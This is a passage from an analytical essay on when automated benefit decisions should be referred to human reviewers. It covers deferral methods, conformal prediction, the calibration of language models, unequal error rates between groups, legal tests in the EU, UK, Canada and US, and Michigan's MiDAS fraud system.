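1. Collect past cases, with the correct answer and a reviewer's decision for each.
2. Train a model on both, so that it can estimate the software's chance of error and the reviewer's chance of error on a new case.
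3. Add the cost of a review to the reviewer's side.
4. Give the case to whichever side has the lower expected cost.

Suppose the software has a 10% chance of error in each of two cases. In the first, a payslip is missing, and a reviewer who phones the employer will be wrong 2% of the time. The second depends on the lodger, and reviewers get those cases wrong 12% of the time. If the office used a flat *h* of 3%, it would refer both. Separate estimates give thresholds of 4% and 14%, so it would refer only the payslip case.

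Developers often train the predictor and the deferral rule together. Minimising the number of mistakes directly is hard, so they minimise a smoother substitute, and much of the theory is about finding substitutes that lead to the right policy. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag with finding such a substitute for a single expert in 2020, and later researchers extended the approach to several experts.

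Recent experiments suggest that the method can learn which experts are accurate on which cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used images that people had labelled, grouped the labellers into three "experts", and added noise so that each expert was reliable on only some kinds of image. It compared the learned method with a simple system that kept any image on which its confidence was at least 50% and sent the rest to a random expert. The learned method chose experts who were substantially more accurate on the images they received than those the simple system chose. However, these specialisms were artificial and sharply defined, and those of welfare officers are probably less distinct.

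The bigger obstacle is data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes labelled cases that include the experts' answers, and explicitly excludes missing answers, changes in the experts' behaviour and limits on their availability from its analysis. A benefits office has all three problems. It has reviewers' decisions only for the cases it referred, its best reviewer may leave, and the correct answer may not emerge until an appeal. I expect most offices would do better by estimating *h* for a few case types than by training a deferral model.

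### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. The software gives a set of answers, and the set grows when the case is harder. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, set out the standard procedure, which for the benefits office would go as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate, say 1%.
2. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model did not train on, say 999.
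3. Score each case by how badly the model did on it. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and find the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.99, which is the 990th. Suppose it is 0.85.
5. For a new case, keep every answer that scores below 0.85, meaning every answer to which the model gives a probability above 15%.

If the model gives "pay" 96% and "stop" 4%, the set contains only "pay", and the decision can go ahead. If it gives them 70% and 30%, the set contains both, and the office refers the case.

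The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 99% of the time. This holds for any model, even one with badly distorted probabilities, although a poor model will produce larger sets and more referrals. The main condition is that new cases come from the same distribution as the 999. If the benefit rules change in January, the guarantee based on last year's cases no longer applies.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose that 8,000 of the year's 100,000 sets contain both answers. Those sets can't miss, so all 1,000 permitted misses could fall among the 92,000 decisions that went ahead without review, an error rate of 1.1%. The guarantee is still useful, but a 95% guarantee would be nearly worthless here, because the software is already right 97% of the time.

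Researchers have started to build referral systems on this basis. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to attach error guarantees to a model that can decline to answer, and *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses it to route cases among several experts without training a deferral model. An office can also show the reviewer the set of answers. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites experiments in which people were more accurate with such a set than with a single prediction. The set is less useful when the only answers are "pay" and "stop", since including both shows only that the case is hard.

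*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges that the practical impact of these methods has lagged behind their progress, and suggests this is because a prediction is almost never what anyone ultimately wants. The benefits office wants fewer people wrongly left without money. A 1% error rate doesn't show how much harm the errors do, because it counts someone who loses €10 the same as someone who loses their home.

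### When confidence misleads

The referral rule depends on the true *e*, but the software supplies only an estimate. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the threshold by the same amount, and that the cost rises with the size of the bias. If the benefits software understates its chance of error by four percentage points, a 5% threshold is effectively 9%. A case with an 8% chance of error then goes unreviewed, which costs €60 more on average than reviewing it.

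DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the bias in eight language models, on tasks that included approving loans and moderating comments. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it chose to pass a case to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. A deployer who checks only a model's average confidence can miss large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but under particular conditions it was 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

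The models' willingness to act varied just as much. Some acted when they were barely more likely to be right than wrong, and others handed over cases that they would have got right nine times in ten. Models did better when they were told how bad a mistake would be compared with handing the case to a person, and were allowed to reason at length. Under those conditions, the share of GPT-5-mini's choices that matched the best policy rose from 65% to 87%. Another model, fine-tuned to work through that comparison, made almost no mistakes, but only when the prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A benefits office that already knew the accuracy for each case could apply the formula directly.

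Many deployers ask a language model how sure it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with 11 models, including older ones such as GPT-4o. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and very overconfident on hard ones. When estimating a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34% confidence but were right less than 10% of the time. This pattern is especially harmful for referral, because the office is trying to catch the hard cases.

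Some models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, while five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's newer models at the time, so a deployer can't assume an upgrade will improve calibration.

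Confident errors are especially damaging because no confidence threshold catches them. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), three AI systems answered questions on Indian contract law and rated their own confidence. Their average ratings ranged from 8.8 to 9.4 out of 10, even though accuracy fell on questions about newer statutes. The rate of high-confidence errors was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. One answer relied on a seven-day period that doesn't exist, when the statute required 30 days' notice. A similar mistake in a benefits letter could make someone lose their right to appeal.

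A badly calibrated score can still rank cases well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. An office with a fixed capacity of 5,000 reviews could use such a score, since it only has to find the most doubtful cases. It would need accurate probabilities if the stakes differed between cases, or if it wanted to know whether 5,000 reviews were enough.

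A model's internal activity may be a better signal of uncertainty than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity contains well-calibrated information about the model's accuracy, and that stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Deployers who rent a model usually lack the access needed to read this information, but they can still check the scores against results. If the software gives each of 300 cases a 5% chance of error, about 15 should turn out wrong. If 27 do, the real error rate is nearer 9%, and the office can correct for it.

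### Unequal referrals and unequal errors

Holding back doubtful cases usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate on average, but it can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In one dataset, when the model answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

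This happens because a model is often confident when it is wrong about the worst group. Jones and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays that show fluid around the lung. Most patients with this condition already have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It will then confidently clear the untreated patients, who most need a doctor, and raising the confidence threshold won't flag them for review.

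The same thing could happen in the benefits office. Suppose that 90,000 decisions concern people with steady wages and 10,000 concern people with irregular earnings, and that the software makes 2,000 errors about the first group and 1,000 about the second. The error rates are 2.2% and 10%. The office refers its 5,000 most doubtful cases:

| | Steady wages | Irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 4,000 (4.4%) | 1,000 (10%) |
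| Software errors among them | 1,400 | 200 |
| Error rate in the cases not referred | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Among the unreferred cases, people with irregular earnings now face nearly 13 times the error rate of the others, up from 4.5 times. They are also more than twice as likely to wait for a reviewer. When the referred cases are included, 3% of which are still wrong after review, the error rate is 8.3% for people with irregular earnings and 0.8% for the others. The gap in percentage points barely changes, but almost all the benefit has gone to the group that was already better off.

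Making groups more equal on one measure tends to make them less equal on another. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups will have equal referral rates at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives a way to cap each group's error rate, but notes that a group with more errors will then get fewer automatic answers. The office may have to choose whether people with irregular earnings face more errors or longer waits.

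A guarantee that looks fair can lead to less equal results once people use the output. Cresswell and colleagues ran randomised trials on three tasks, in which participants received either conformal prediction sets or no help. The sets helped some groups more than others. When the researchers adjusted them so that every group had the same chance of a set containing the right answer, the differences in people's accuracy grew. They attribute this to the harder groups needing larger sets to reach the same guarantee, since larger sets are less useful to the person choosing. They recommend equalising set size instead.

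Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold, although neutral on its face, can amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010 if it sends some groups into a slower or less consistent process. They consider it legally safer to show the reviewer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow than to withhold the uncertain ones. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the flag leads to better decisions.

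The most convincing remedy is to train the model to be about equally accurate for every group before it abstains on any cases. When Jones and colleagues trained models this way, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. The training required knowing which group each person belonged to, and a welfare agency may not have that information or may not be allowed to use it.

### Rules that never register doubt

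Everything so far assumes that the software estimates its own error, but a fixed rule produces no such estimate. Suppose a rule stops any payment when recorded income exceeds €1,500 in a month. A claimant earns €900 a month, but her employer pays December's wages late, on 2 January, and January's on the 31st. The record shows €1,800 for January, so the software stops her payment. It has applied the rule correctly, and its output would be the same if she had really earned €1,800 that month. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, had the same problem on a vast scale.

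*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, where a person takes over when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, where a person must notice that an output is wrong. A fixed rule leaves only error detection. This depends on the error being visible, and €1,800 looks like any other income on the reviewer's screen.

The office can add its own signals. A check for two wage payments from one employer in the same month would have caught this case, as would a comparison with the claimant's usual income. Such checks find only the problems somebody anticipated. For the rest, the office has to estimate *e* by investigating a random sample of the rule's decisions. If a third of the sampled stops are wrong, the next stop under that rule has roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and it should go to a reviewer even though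 the software flagged no uncertainty.

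## Impact on rights as a reason to interrupt

Suppose the benefits software estimates a 99% chance that stopping a payment is correct, and its estimates are well calibrated. A €40 review isn't worthwhile if the claimant would lose €20, but a 1% chance of error may be too high if she would lose her home. The referral rule already accounts for both the chance of error and the harm it would cause. However high the stakes, though, it never refers a case that the reviewer is more likely than the software to get wrong.

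There can still be good reasons to involve a person. The software's confidence may be wrong, and that mistake does the most harm where the stakes are highest. A reviewer who talks to the claimant may learn something that isn't in the file. The law may also entitle the claimant to a hearing or an official's judgement, whether or not that would make the outcome more accurate.

### What makes an impact serious

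Five features of a decision matter here:

- *Severity* is how much the affected person stands to lose, such as €20, a month's income or a home.
- *Reversibility* is how far a later correction would put the person back where they would have been. Back pay restores lost income but not a lost tenancy.
- *Speed of harm* is how soon the harm arrives compared with how long a correction takes. If the rent is due in two weeks and an appeal takes six months, the appeal comes too late.
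- *Vulnerability* is how much worse the same loss would be for this person than for most people, perhaps because they are ill or have no savings.
- *Discretion* is the room that the law leaves for judgement, for example about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. A model can predict what officials usually decide, but a confident prediction isn't the judgement the law asks for.

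The need for speed can also be a reason to act before a person reviews the decision. The ICO says an automated decision to freeze a bank account for possible fraud can be significant, because it affects the customer's finances and may have knock-on effects. But if the suspicion is correct, a thief could empty the account before a reviewer sees the case. The bank would do better to freeze the account at once and have a person review the decision within hours. The customer would still be entitled to the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

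### Where governments draw the line

Both Article 22 and its British replacement apply to decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, as a visa refusal or a fine does. To help deployers recognise similarly significant effects, the ICO's draft lists areas of life to consider, including finances, work, health, education, housing, essential services and reputation. An automatic refusal of online credit qualifies, but a film recommendation usually doesn't.

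The list is broad and sets no thresholds, so a deployer has to judge how large an effect on someone's finances must be to count. The ICO recognises that the same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another, such as a child. It advises deployers that can't confidently separate the two groups to give everyone the safeguards. This is sensible advice for a benefits office, which rarely knows who has savings or a landlord who will wait for the rent.

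The British rules may change again. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a dedicated AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk.

Canada has a graded test. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels:

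| Level | Impact | Typical duration | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software alone |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software alone |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

These levels come from the version of the directive in force in 2024. A consultation draft from that year, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement for a final human decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

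Departments determine a system's impact level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its May 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and Level III starts at 51% of the maximum. The questions about impact on people are worth up to 52 points, or 31% of the maximum. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them could still be at Level II if it scored few points on the other questions.

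Good safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system that scores 95 points, or 56%, is at Level III, but the deduction brings it down to about 81 points, or 48%, and software may then decide alone. This is a strange way to settle whether someone needs a human decision, because testing the data for bias doesn't make an eviction any easier to reverse, though it may be reasonable for a general measure of risk. The tool's instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know an answer, which can also lower the level.

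For federal agencies, the United States uses a single category, "high-impact AI", which Vought (2025) defines in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on such things as civil rights, health, housing or access to government services. This category replaced separate ones for effects on rights and on safety, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

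M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it determines whether someone remains eligible for benefits, or detects benefit fraud. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the required safeguards, which include suitable human oversight and, "when appropriate", timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum doesn't generally require a person to decide first. It also allows for some safety mechanisms that must act immediately, without human approval.

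An agency can't avoid Canada's directive or M-25-21 simply by adding a person to the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer, and M-25-21 allows AI to count as high-impact with or without human oversight. Both therefore avoid the incentive for token review that Article 22 creates. But Canada's directive also covers software that follows only human-defined rules, which M-25-21 excludes. The memorandum wouldn't apply if a US federal agency stopped payments under a crude income limit, such as the €1,500 rule that caught the claimant with late wages.

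### A hearing before the money stops

These tests classify decisions by their effects but don't account for how much a further safeguard would help. American constitutional law does, and two of its leading cases concern stopped benefits, though neither involved automated decisions.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare payments in New York City. The city gave claimants seven days' notice before stopping their payments. During that time, they could ask a higher official to review the case and could send a written statement, but they couldn't speak to the official. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

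The Court held that the hearing must take place before payments stop, because stopping them during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone struggling to get food is also less able to challenge a bureaucracy. The hearing could be informal, but the claimant had to be able to speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the decision under review. The Court considered written statements unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't get professional help.

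The Court accepted that the city would keep paying some ineligible people during the wait and probably never recover the money. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to pay money it didn't owe, even to people who had committed fraud.

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) reached the opposite result for disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. He disputed one point in a letter, and his payments stopped that summer. The Court held that the government didn't owe him an evidentiary hearing first. It weighed three factors:

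1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so the Court thought that losing them would usually do less harm than losing welfare, even though a claimant could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. Medical reports are easier to assess on paper than a witness's honesty. Claimants could also have a representative inspect the evidence, and could reply in writing before payments stopped. The Court concluded that the cost of offering everyone a prior hearing would be out of proportion to the benefit.

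The Court was judging the typical recipient, and Eldridge may have been worse off. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and all had to sleep in one bed. A procedure designed for the average claimant can fail the most vulnerable, even if its estimate of the average is correct.

### The benefits office under both cases

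The office's claimants are closer to those in *Goldberg* if it pays a means-tested benefit, and to those in *Mathews* if it pays people regardless of their savings or other income. Some invented figures show why the difference matters.

Suppose the average payment is €600 a month, and correcting a wrongful stop on appeal takes six months. The software proposes 6,000 stops a year, of which 2,000 are wrong. Before stopping the money, the office could send each claimant its reasons, keep paying for another month, and offer a one-hour hearing to anyone who objects. Say 1,500 of the 2,000 entitled claimants ask for a hearing and win, while 500 claimants who aren't entitled ask for one and lose.

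The extra month costs the office €2.4 million in payments to 4,000 people who aren't entitled to them. The 2,000 hearings cost €160,000 at €80 each. In return, 1,500 people avoid having €3,600 each withheld, a total of €5.4 million. They would have received that money eventually, so they gain relief from the hardship of waiting. The procedure is worth its cost if withholding each euro would have caused at least 47 cents' worth of harm. That seems too high for someone with savings, but quite plausible for someone who would fall behind on rent.

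The type of hearing should depend on the dispute. The claimant whose employer paid her December wages late could correct the mistake by sending two payslips, if the letter told her which income the software had counted. When the dispute is about whether a lodger is really a partner, the decision may depend on whether the official believes the claimant, so she should be able to speak in person.

A reviewer who checks the file and approves the stop hasn't given the claimant a hearing. Under *Goldberg*, that reviewer shouldn't conduct the hearing either, because they took part in the decision. The office therefore needs a second person for contested cases, and a plan based only on the number of file reviews would leave that person out.

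### Allowing software to grant but not refuse

Some rules apply only to decisions that go against someone. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions, but insurers can still use software to speed up approvals. Canada's consultation draft requires an individual explanation only when a department denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action.

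Without the words "delay" and "modify" in the Californian law, an insurer could leave a request pending for weeks, or approve three sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor had asked for ten, and claim that its software had not refused anything.

In the benefits office, a one-sided rule would send all 6,000 proposed stops to reviewers, who have time for 5,000. It would leave the 94,000 approvals to the software, including 1,000 that are wrong. Suppose the software overpays someone by €300 a month for two years, and the office then asks for the money back. Repaying the €7,200 at €100 a month would take six years. That debt may well hurt the person more than a wrongful stop that the office corrects within weeks.

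Who bears the loss depends on the rules for reclaiming it. In *Goldberg*, the Court expected the public to bear most of it, because recipients had no money to repay it. The disability programme in *Mathews* allowed the government to seek a refund or reduce other payments. It made an exception for people who were not at fault, if recovery would defeat the law's purpose or be "against equity and good conscience". A person should apply that exception because it requires discretion.

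A wrongful grant can also harm someone else. If a council allocates a flat to the wrong family, the family that should have had it keeps waiting, and may never learn why. Approving an unnecessary and risky medical treatment can harm the patient.

One-sided automation therefore works best where the institution pays for its own mistaken approvals. The benefits office could adopt it if it also promised that people who had reported their circumstances honestly would not have to repay overpayments caused by its errors. Otherwise, it should also send reviewers the approvals that could leave someone with a large debt, such as those for people with irregular earnings.

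### The argument for a right to a human decision

Some people think that anyone facing a serious decision is entitled to have a person make it, even if software would make fewer mistakes. Two arguments for such a right often get mixed together. The argument from accuracy goes like this:

1. People facing serious decisions are entitled to a reasonably accurate procedure.
2. Software alone is not accurate enough for these decisions, and a human decision would be more accurate.
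3. So they are entitled to a human decision.

The second premise is an empirical claim that will be true of some systems and false of others. Where it's false, the argument favours the software.

The argument from dignity doesn't depend on error rates:

1. An institution that seriously affects someone's life should treat them as a person who can offer reasons and is owed reasons in return.
2. That requires a decision-maker who can understand their account, respond to it and answer for the result.
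3. Only a human being can do all of this.
4. So they are entitled to a human decision, even a less accurate one.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered arguments based on accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to other people. He found that none of them justified a general right to a human decision. Human decisions often lack the qualities the dignity argument depends on, since an official may rely on a stereotype or give a stock reason that played no part in the decision. Huq instead proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

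Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, partly answer this with two further grounds for human intervention, drawn from the history of European data protection law. One is contestability, because people should not lose control over decisions that affect them. The other is accountability, because an organisation should not lose control over its own decisions and then deny responsibility for them. They agree that human intervention "is not a panacea", and would treat it less as an individual right than as a duty on the organisation, which must assess whether its reviewers make a real difference.

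Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judgement on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. An official who stops a benefit could one day need to claim it, but software never will. This difference is real, but it supports judgement by a jury more strongly than judgement by an official who is unlikely ever to be poor.

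The third premise of the dignity argument has also weakened. A language model can now discuss a claimant's account and revise its answer, sometimes more patiently than an overworked official. It still can't be held responsible for the result. That is a reason to have an identifiable person who answers for the decision and can change it after hearing the claimant, but not to require that a person make every serious decision from the start.

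The stronger right can lead to many more wrong decisions. If software wrongly refuses 2% of 1,000 eligible applicants and human officials wrongly refuse 5%, requiring human decisions adds 30 wrongful refusals, and those 30 people might not feel that anyone had respected their dignity.

Letting each person choose would reduce this problem. California's privacy regulations let consumers opt out of some automated decisions, with significant exceptions, according to Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. But a right that people must ask for helps the confident and well informed most. The Court in *Goldberg* cited an observation that few welfare recipients have the security and tenacity an appeal requires. Institutions should therefore arrange hearings for the gravest decisions without waiting for a request.

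### Combining uncertainty and impact

The EDPS (2026) advises institutions to match oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people's rights is high. The benefits office could do this by setting a separate response for each combination of uncertainty and impact. It might count a chance of error above 5% as high uncertainty. For decisions made by a fixed rule, it would use the rule's sampled error rate as the chance of error.

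| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact:** a small loss that the office can soon correct | The software decides, and staff check a random sample. | The software asks the claimant for the missing record. A reviewer takes the case if time allows. |
| **High impact:** the loss of a month's income or a large future debt | The office sends its reasons, leaves existing payments unchanged for a month, and offers a hearing. | A reviewer checks the file and contacts the claimant before the office proposes anything. A different person holds any hearing. |
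| **Very high impact:** a loss that back pay can't repair, or a decision that the law leaves to discretion | A person hears the claimant and decides. The software only assembles the file. | A person hears the claimant and decides, and a second person must agree to any adverse decision. |

If waiting would cause serious harm, as with the stolen bank account, the software can take the least damaging temporary step, and a person reviews the case within hours.

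The office would still have to choose which of the 4,000 claimants who didn't object to review. The 2,000 hearings would take 2,000 of its 2,500 review hours, leaving time for 1,000 half-hour reviews. Of the 4,000 claimants, 500 are entitled to their money, and a random selection would include about 125 of them. The office would probably find more by starting with people whose records suggest that they couldn't reply, such as those in hospital or those whose letters came back unopened.

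## When to suspend the whole system

Reviews and hearings correct one decision at a time, so if a faulty rule is causing the mistakes, only suspending the system protects people whose cases nobody has reviewed.

Case-by-case review can also hide the fault. Suppose the benefits office's €1,500 income rule wrongly stops 60 payments in January because employers paid December's wages late. Ten reviewers each handle about 40 files that month, including six of these cases. They phone different employers, restore the payments and close the files. The office records 60 successful reviews, but nobody has noted that all 60 errors had the same cause.

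### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handles claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. From October 2013 to August 2015 it could accuse people of fraud, rule that they had committed it and start collecting the money without anyone reading the file. The steps appear in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a 2020 ruling in a case that five claimants brought:

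1. The software flagged a discrepancy between the wages an employer reported and what the claimant had declared.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. The form didn't warn that silence would count as fraud.
3. If no reply came, it recorded intentional fraud by default. Some answers had the same result, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. The software had no way of determining intent.
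4. It demanded the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the finding became final. The software then had tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could take money from wages.

Small bookkeeping differences could start this process. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

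In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had checked some of its automatic fraud findings and found no fraud in 93% of those cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427. The rate fell as the state checked more cases, and the agency eventually reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automatic findings, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone, so the state may have been right to ask for the money back but wrong to punish them.

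Another 22,589 findings had gone to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but involving a person clearly didn't remove the fault. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, 72% of 6,872 reversals came from the agency's practice of spreading people's wages evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those when they claimed benefits. An investigator who used the same method would confirm the software's mistake. Ending the practice would have prevented nearly 5,000 of these wrong findings.

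### Signals of a shared fault

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which uses data from many decisions over days or weeks. A fault that affects many decisions is much easier to see with systemic oversight.

Repeated overrides for the same reason are probably the most informative signal. The EDPS wants deployers to record and analyse every override. This works best if reviewers choose the reason from a short list, because 60 entries marked "wages paid late" are easier to spot than 60 differently worded notes.

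A sudden change in refusals is the easiest signal to track, since the office can count refusals every day without knowing which are correct. But refusals also rise when the law changes or a large employer closes. A fault that has been there since launch may show no sudden change unless the office compares the new system with the old one. In Michigan, that comparison would have shown a large change. The fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported.

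A difference in refusal rates between groups can reveal a fault that the overall error rate hides, such as one that affects only people with irregular earnings. But refusal rates can also differ because the groups differ in entitlement, so the office should compare how often it wrongly refuses people in each group.

Appeals are the warning sign institutions most often already have, but they can be very misleading. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. The other 62,784 were never appealed, and the agency later reversed roughly 44,000 of those findings.

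Many people didn't appeal because they didn't know about the accusation in time. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants in the lawsuit, had stopped receiving benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in 2014. In 2015 it found her guilty of fraud and imposed a $28,380 penalty on top of $7,095 in overpayments. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and learned the full amount from her credit report.

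People who appeal also tend to have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate on appeal may exaggerate the error rate. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the appealed fraud findings, whereas about 30% of the unappealed findings survived the agency's review. Still, a system that loses 92% of its appeals needs immediate investigation. Appeals are also slow. The backlog of all the agency's appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the agency turned off automatic fraud findings.

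### Setting the threshold in advance

A random sample avoids these problems because it includes people who never complained. Suppose the benefits office makes 5,000 decisions a month about changes in earnings and investigates a random 300 of them. If 4% of decisions are normally wrong, a month's sample should contain 300 × 0.04 = 12 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 3.4.

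One month the sample contains 24 errors, 12 more than expected, or about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the true error rate were still 4%, 24 or more errors would occur about once in 870 months. The office can be fairly sure that something has changed, though the sample doesn't show what.

It would be a mistake to wait for evidence that strong. The table shows three possible thresholds for suspending these decisions:

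| Errors in the sample that trigger a suspension | Average time between false alarms | Chance that one sample catches a doubled error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 17 months | 92% |
| 20 or more | 4.4 years | 83% |
| 24 or more | 72 years | 53% |

To choose between thresholds of 24 and 20, the office needs to know what a false alarm costs. Suppose a needless two-week suspension costs €100,000, mostly in payments to people who aren't entitled to them. Suppose also that each mistake costs €2,000 and that a doubled error rate means 200 extra mistakes a month, or €400,000. The lower threshold adds about €21,000 a year in false alarms, but it catches a doubled error rate three weeks sooner on average, which saves about €270,000. It is therefore worthwhile if such a fault occurs at least once every 12 years or so.

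Checking a second sample before suspending the system works even better. If the office draws another 300 cases whenever the first sample has 18 or more errors, and suspends only if the second sample also has 18 or more, it will have a false alarm about once in 24 years. It will still detect a doubled error rate 85% of the time.

Monthly samples of 300 would take 3,600 of the office's 5,000 reviews a year, so it would need more staff or would have to sample quarterly and risk detecting problems later. The number of cases sampled matters more than the percentage. The EDPS gives 10% of decisions as an example of a sampling rate, which for this office would be 10,000 cases a year, twice what it can review. For an office with 500 decisions a year, 10% would be only 50 cases, which would normally contain two errors and could easily miss a doubling of the error rate.

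The EDPS also recommends that samples include both positive and negative outcomes. Only 6% of all the office's decisions stop a payment, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 18 stops. If the share of stops that were wrongful rose from a third to two-thirds, the sample would contain only about six more errors. The office should therefore sample stops separately.

A threshold based on the normal error rate is useless if that rate is already too high. MiDAS may well have been wrong about fraud from its first month, in which case there was no acceptable error rate to compare later months against. An office therefore also needs an absolute limit on errors, which it can test before launch.

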